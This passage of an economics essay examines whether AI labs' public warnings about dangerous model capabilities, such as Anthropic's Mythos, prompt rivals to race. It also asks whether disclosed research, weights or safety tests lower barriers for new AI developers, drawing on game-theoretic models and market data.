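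b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

So B speeds up after 1.4/2.8, or half, of the warnings. An advanced laboratory now warns only if the cost is below 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it reports 10% of its findings. Other laboratories warn if the cost is below 0.9 and report 22.5%. Out of 100 dangerous findings, advanced laboratories publish 6 of their 60 and the others 9 of their 40, so 40% of the 15 warnings come from advanced laboratories. This is exactly B's threshold, which is why B is willing to speed up only half the time.

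Suppose instead that the law required laboratories to publish every finding. Advanced laboratories could no longer hide, so B's belief after each report would be 0.6 and it would always speed up. Out of 100 findings, B would speed up after all 100 instead of 7.5, and defenders would get 100 warnings instead of 15.

Whether voluntary warnings or compulsory publication is safer depends on how much good a warning does. In Ding's illustration, defenders' repairs cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's rush raises it by 4. On those figures, for every 100 findings, voluntary warnings would prevent about 0.15 accidents and compulsory publication would cause one additional accident. If repairs did more good than rushing did harm, compulsory publication would also reduce accidents. The calculation ignores the possibility that a company required to publish every danger it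 finds may look for fewer.

### Paying companies to warn

A government might offer a reward to draw out more warnings. If the reward raised *b* from 1.4 to 1.96 in the example, laboratories would publish 21 of every 100 findings instead of 15. But B would speed up after 70% of them, so the number of speed-ups would nearly double, from 7.5 to 14.7 per 100 findings. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories would stay at 40%. An official who only counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would see an improvement and miss the extra speed-ups.

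Without any reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accidents in the model. The sender bears the burden of issuing the warning, loses out if B catches up and shares the harm of any accident, so it warns only if it expects the repairs to reduce the risk of an accident by more than B's rush increases it. Rewards weaken that guarantee, and Ding counts publicity as a reward. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right that the warning helped sell the product, Anthropic would have had a reason to issue it even if it made an accident more likely.

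All of this is theory, based on invented numbers and two established laboratories. The model has no entrant, so it cannot show whether warnings concentrate the industry, though a newcomer that could not speed up would fall further behind if both leaders did. The result also depends on B having a real chance to catch up. Ding points out that if A's lead were out of reach, news of it would discourage B instead. That could be truer of a small laboratory than of OpenAI.

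### Did rivals speed up after Mythos?

OpenAI moved quickly after the Mythos announcement, but much of what it did was already under way. Two days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. On 14 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work. It also widened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which had started in February, two months before Anthropic's warning. Giving defenders better tools also differs from speeding up in Ding's sense, which means pushing for more capable models.

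GPT-5.5, which followed within weeks, was such a model. The AI Security Institute found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but Anthropic's lead lasted about three weeks. The warning can hardly have led OpenAI to develop the model, because Axios was already writing about it two days after the announcement. At most, the warning could have affected the release date, and Ding says that public records are not enough to determine whether it did.

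There is better evidence that news of progress makes a laboratory hurry, though it does not involve safety. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Drug companies instead waited for a competitor's results, but a mathematical prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a company cannot win one by waiting.

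Chinese developers noticed Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* includes a comment predicting that AI companies would become more secretive to prevent leaks. In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, said China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By August ByteDance was developing a rival, according to Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). A company that names Mythos as its target learned of the model from Anthropic, but it would probably have been trying to catch the American leaders anyway.

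The warning may have affected newcomers more through the US government's response. *China's Mythos Moment* says the model's potential for damage drove the White House to set up something close to a licensing system for new frontier models. Getting a licence takes a newcomer time and money, whether or not it learned anything from the announcement.

### Telling only officials

As a remedy, Ding suggests giving companies a confidential way to warn defenders. Suppose that in the worked example a confidential warning is worth 1.2 to the sender, compared with 1.4 for a public one, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will then go public only if the extra 0.2 is at least as large as the loss it expects from B's response. If B sped up after more than 10% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would warn confidentially and B would have no reason to speed up, so B settles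 at 10%. The table shows what happens to 100 dangerous findings under each rule, assuming that B cannot see confidential reports.

| Rule | Warnings sent | Warnings the public can read | Times the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 31 | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| Voluntary, confidential only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Compulsory, public | 100 | 100 | 100 |
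| Compulsory, confidential | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Offering both channels gives the public more warnings to read, because companies have less to fear from publishing. But the model has another stable outcome in which nobody publishes. If B took any public warning as proof of a lead and always sped up, no company would publish for an extra 0.2, and all warnings would be confidential.

American law already resembles the last row for the disclosures that matter most here. Rivals can test a model by the time its developer must publish a transparency report, and the developer's summaries of risk from internal use stay confidential. The risk Ding describes is therefore small under current law. It would be much larger under proposals such as the AI Futures Project's, which would require companies to report publicly what their internal models can do.

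When safety reports are confidential, a newcomer can't learn from them which dangerous abilities to expect in its own next model, which tests would find them or which safeguards have failed. Customers and researchers have to trust whoever did read the reports. METR has partly filled that gap by reading unredacted drafts of Anthropic's risk reports, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and again in 2026. METR (2026) includes a synopsis of what Anthropic removed from the public version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

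A confidential channel can also include leading developers while excluding newcomers. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos included Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves. The partners could use the model for defensive work before the public had access, and they agreed to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could. They received access because the world depends on their software, which is a sensible reason, but a start-up training a competing model got only the public documents. OpenAI's programme was more open, promising clear, objective criteria for access and aiming to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In October Anthropic also widened access, with three tiers for which security professionals can apply. Both schemes help small security firms, but neither gives a new developer information about how the models work.

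Publishing confidential reports after a delay would give newcomers some of this information. Anthropic planned something similar for Mythos, promising to publish details of flaws once developers had fixed them and to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Indirect leakage also fades as rivals catch up. OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos within a month, so the leaders could have learned little about who was ahead from a report on Mythos's dangers released after six months. A newcomer could still have used that report to choose tests and safeguards. A fixed delay would work less well for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, because a better research method may stay valuable for longer than a lead in hacking did.

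## Could an entrant use what is disclosed?

Anyone could read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, but only a handful of companies could have built a comparable model in response. Publishing research would raise the same problem. It could let newcomers in if they stay out because they don't know how the leaders train their models. But if the obstacle is affording the computing power or finding customers, publication would mostly help companies that already have both.

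### The market in 2026

The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also found that the number of companies offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that few keep that position for more than a few months.

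Far fewer companies compete to have the best model regardless of price, and the lead changes often among companies that were already near the top. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The last three leads were each about a point, well inside the margin of error, and from February to April Anthropic was never more than about three points behind.

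Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On cyber tests, the lag was four to seven months in a UK AI Security Institute analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests, but Moonshot chose which results to publish.

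Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data, reports that the most expensive training run costs about ten times as much as the most expensive one did in 2023. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a leading model to hardware and 29–49% to research staff.

### Why a good idea may not be enough

In 1986 the economist David Teece set out a theory of why inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that follow them. In his theory, who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets needed to sell it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied the theory to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* in 2024. They expected that neither patents nor secrecy would keep rivals out for long, but that a few companies' control of complementary assets would still produce a highly concentrated market.

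Their best example is synthetic insulin. The patents on its formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. Likewise, competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop quite well, but could not draw users away.

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets for AI. The table's right-hand column, which is not from their paper, covers what a newcomer could get from published documents.

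| Asset | What publication could supply |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Methods that need less of it, but no chips |
| Systems for serving many users | Cheaper ways to run a model, but no data centres |
| Safety procedures | Test methods, and frameworks to copy |
| Benchmarks | The tests themselves |
| Training data | A description of the sources, but not the data |
| Feedback from users | Nothing |

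Current safety disclosures help with safety procedures and benchmarks, which are probably the cheapest of the six to acquire. The disclosures could matter more if the rules tighten, because Azoulay and colleagues warn that strict safety requirements could strengthen incumbents, as European privacy law seems to have done among web service providers.

The other assets an entrant would need belong to few companies. The OECD reports that in 2023 three providers had 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for chips used to train AI. It puts capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and a forecast $660 billion in 2026.

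OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google using an idea it had published, but they also needed billions of dollars from incumbents. The idea was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google was overtaken even though it also had the money and the computing power. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at nearly $14 billion and list Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib reply that capital always comes from earlier successes, and that none of these investors owns the newcomer outright. That is a fair reply, but a newcomer without such a partner could not have done the same with the transformer paper.

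### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market, such as a railway line, that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. AI looks like one because training a model costs a lot and answering each additional question costs very little. Korinek and Vipra add that a company can sell the same model for many uses, from copy-editing to health advice, which spreads the training cost further. They found that competition was fierce in November 2024, when 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, but warned that rising costs could reduce the number of companies the market can support.

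Suppose that developers together earn $40 billion a year after paying to run their models, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $5 billion a year. The market can support eight. If the cost then triples to $15 billion while earnings double to $80 billion, it can support only five. If published research let every company avoid a third of that cost, it would fall to $10 billion, and the market could support eight again. (More competitors would also push earnings down, so the real gain would be smaller.)

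Goldstein and Salib accept that the fixed cost should be judged against the size of the market, and they think it is small by that measure. They argue that training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion in a year when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue. They also expect followers to keep up indefinitely, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a $300 million training run would cost about $106 million after one year and $37.5 million after two.

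Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost just over $5 million to train. The weaker GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Critics object that the V3 figure leaves out the cost of research. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research is now done, so anyone can produce a model like V3 for about $5 million. But that is possible only because DeepSeek published its methods, so their answer also supports the view that publication makes entry cheaper.

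Neither paper gives much weight to the data that companies collect from users. Goldstein and Salib say developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems whose answers can be checked, and Korinek and Vipra say user data is not the main source of improvement. Having no customers therefore handicaps a newcomer less in training a model than in selling one.

### What followers have done with less computing power

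Companies have reached similar scores on Epoch AI's index with very different amounts of computing power, which suggests that knowing how to train a model matters a great deal.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
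| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Epoch AI describes its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the margins of error on the last four scores overlap. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computing. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, that would explain only about a 1.6-fold reduction. Moonshot may have had better methods, learned from its rivals' models or done well on tests that overstate followers' abilities.

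The best-known method to spread after publication is the one for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced these models with o1 in late 2024 but did not explain how it had trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method and released the weights of its model, R1. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, which excludes the cost of the base model. By December, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released open-weight models that scored higher than an updated R1, each with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated computing.

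This timing fits the claim that publication helped, although these companies might have worked out the method themselves. They also had plenty of complementary assets. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and both it and Tencent have invested in Moonshot. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around the time R1 appeared, so the boost did not close the gap permanently.

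Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, offer a way to estimate how much an entrant could save by using disclosed knowledge. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but less than 10% of that went on final training runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, data generation and models it never released. The pattern was similar at two smaller Chinese developers, whose spending became public when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs took 12% of Z.ai's $216 million and 23% of MiniMax's $141 million.

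A follower that knew which experiments had worked could skip many of the others. MiniMax spent about $109 million on computing other than its final training runs, so avoiding half of that would have cut its total computing spending by nearly 40%. If followers already learned this much from the leaders, they would be expected to spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

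Publishing a finished model's weights lets newcomers build on a model that somebody else has paid to train. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced by the end of that year were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers went on adopting OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The leak brought in many firms that adapted models, but few that could challenge the leaders. A published training method helps newcomers less than published weights do, since they must still pay for the training.

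### How long secrets last

A disclosure rule adds little to what rivals know if they would learn a lab's secrets within months anyway. They can learn them by hiring its staff, studying its model's answers, or making the same discoveries themselves.

The clearest case of staff taking what they knew to a new competitor is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. xAI had a model in the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding, and Epoch AI estimates that it was the first company to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to hire from the leaders at a premium, and that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power. Knowledge that moves with people therefore goes mostly to rich entrants, whereas any start-up could read a published paper for free.

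But some knowledge is hard to write down. Azoulay and colleagues compare training a model to a craft, since researchers choose many settings by intuition and trial and error. In genetic engineering, the basic science was open to all, but for years the techniques spread mainly through long apprenticeships with the pioneers. A newcomer with all the published methods might still struggle to use them without hiring someone who had used them before.

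Rivals can also learn from a model's answers by training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Distillation requires access to the model, so a company can prevent it for as long as it reserves its best model for internal use or chosen partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. The OECD lists such selective access among the risks to competition.

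Independent rediscovery is harder to measure, because followers can match a model's performance without using the same methods. But they have become faster at matching. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o within seven months of its release.

These lags suggest that publishing research six months late would rarely help the best followers build a comparable model sooner. It could still save them money, because they now pay for experiments others have already run. It would help weaker followers more, as they may take much longer to catch up.

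Secrets about automated research could last longer. Like the AI Futures Project, Korinek and Vipra worry that a laboratory could use its own models to pull ever further ahead. Departing staff cannot take those models with them, and rivals cannot study models kept for internal use. To keep the lead from growing, Korinek and Vipra suggest mandatory sharing of research results and quick access for outsiders to the leaders' best tools. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes the worry more serious, but competitors have not yet fallen far behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October and May.

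### An incumbent that chooses how open to be

Incumbents may respond to a disclosure rule by changing their prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a setting with an incumbent developer that sells access to an AI model, a customer that builds an application on it, and a rival developer that arrives later. The incumbent sets a fee and decides how open to be, for example by publishing documentation, tools or weights. Greater openness makes its model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But it also makes switching easier, because the customer can reuse some of what the incumbent publishes when adapting the rival's model.

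Experience works the other way. The more the customer uses the incumbent's model, the better it gets at adapting that particular model. In the second period the customer stays if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is its use in the first period, k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of adapting the same model again, and η is the incumbent's openness. The table applies the formulas of Xu and colleagues to numbers they use for illustration, in which the fee can be 0.5 or 2.5 and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. Total benefit is the sum of both developers' profits, the customer's profit and the gain to the people who use the application.

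| k | Fee | Openness | Customer's later choice | Total benefit | Total benefit if the law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival | 154 | 154 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | Incumbent | 59 | 154 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | Incumbent | 159 | 154 |

When experience matters little, the incumbent publishes everything, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, the incumbent hides most of what a rival could use. When experience matters most, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the incumbent publishes nearly everything.

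A law requiring full openness makes the customer switch to the rival in all three cases. The law helps most where the incumbent had been secretive. In the last case it reduces total benefit by about 3%, because an incumbent that cannot keep its customer has no reason to charge the low fee, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". With these numbers it arises only when k lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, so the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. The trap can disappear if the customer can carry some of its experience over to the rival's model.

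The model assumes that both developers' systems are equally capable, and it leaves out the research needed to build them. It therefore applies to competition for application builders and cannot predict who will train the next leading AI system.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant such as Meta, but doubted that its openness would last. Meta released Llama's weights through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing that model's weights. Chinese developers have partly taken Meta's place. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

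### Leaders, followers and applications

At the frontier, published research would mostly help companies that can already pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run, such as Meta, xAI and Alibaba. For a start-up in the entry model, even a large spillover (S) would be smaller than the cost of entry (E). Helping a few large challengers could still make the market much less concentrated. If three equal firms became six, with no start-ups among them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall from 3,333 to 1,667, below the level that American agencies call highly concentrated.

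A company just behind the frontier, such as MiniMax, spends little enough that avoiding failed experiments would make a real difference. But the savings might not turn these companies into leaders. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls their market "brutally competitive", so customers would probably receive much of the gain through lower prices. It also predicts that closed models will keep making more valuable tasks possible, so the followers would always be catching up.

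Companies that build applications have little use for training methods, since they can rent or download a model from dozens of developers. They gain more from being able to switch between models, which depends on common interfaces, downloadable weights and reusable tests. Published safety tests could help, because a hospital's software supplier could run the same tests on each model it considered. These tests would be less help in competing with a large company that builds its own AI into office software or a search engine its customers already use. The OECD considers such bundling a risk even as model prices fall.
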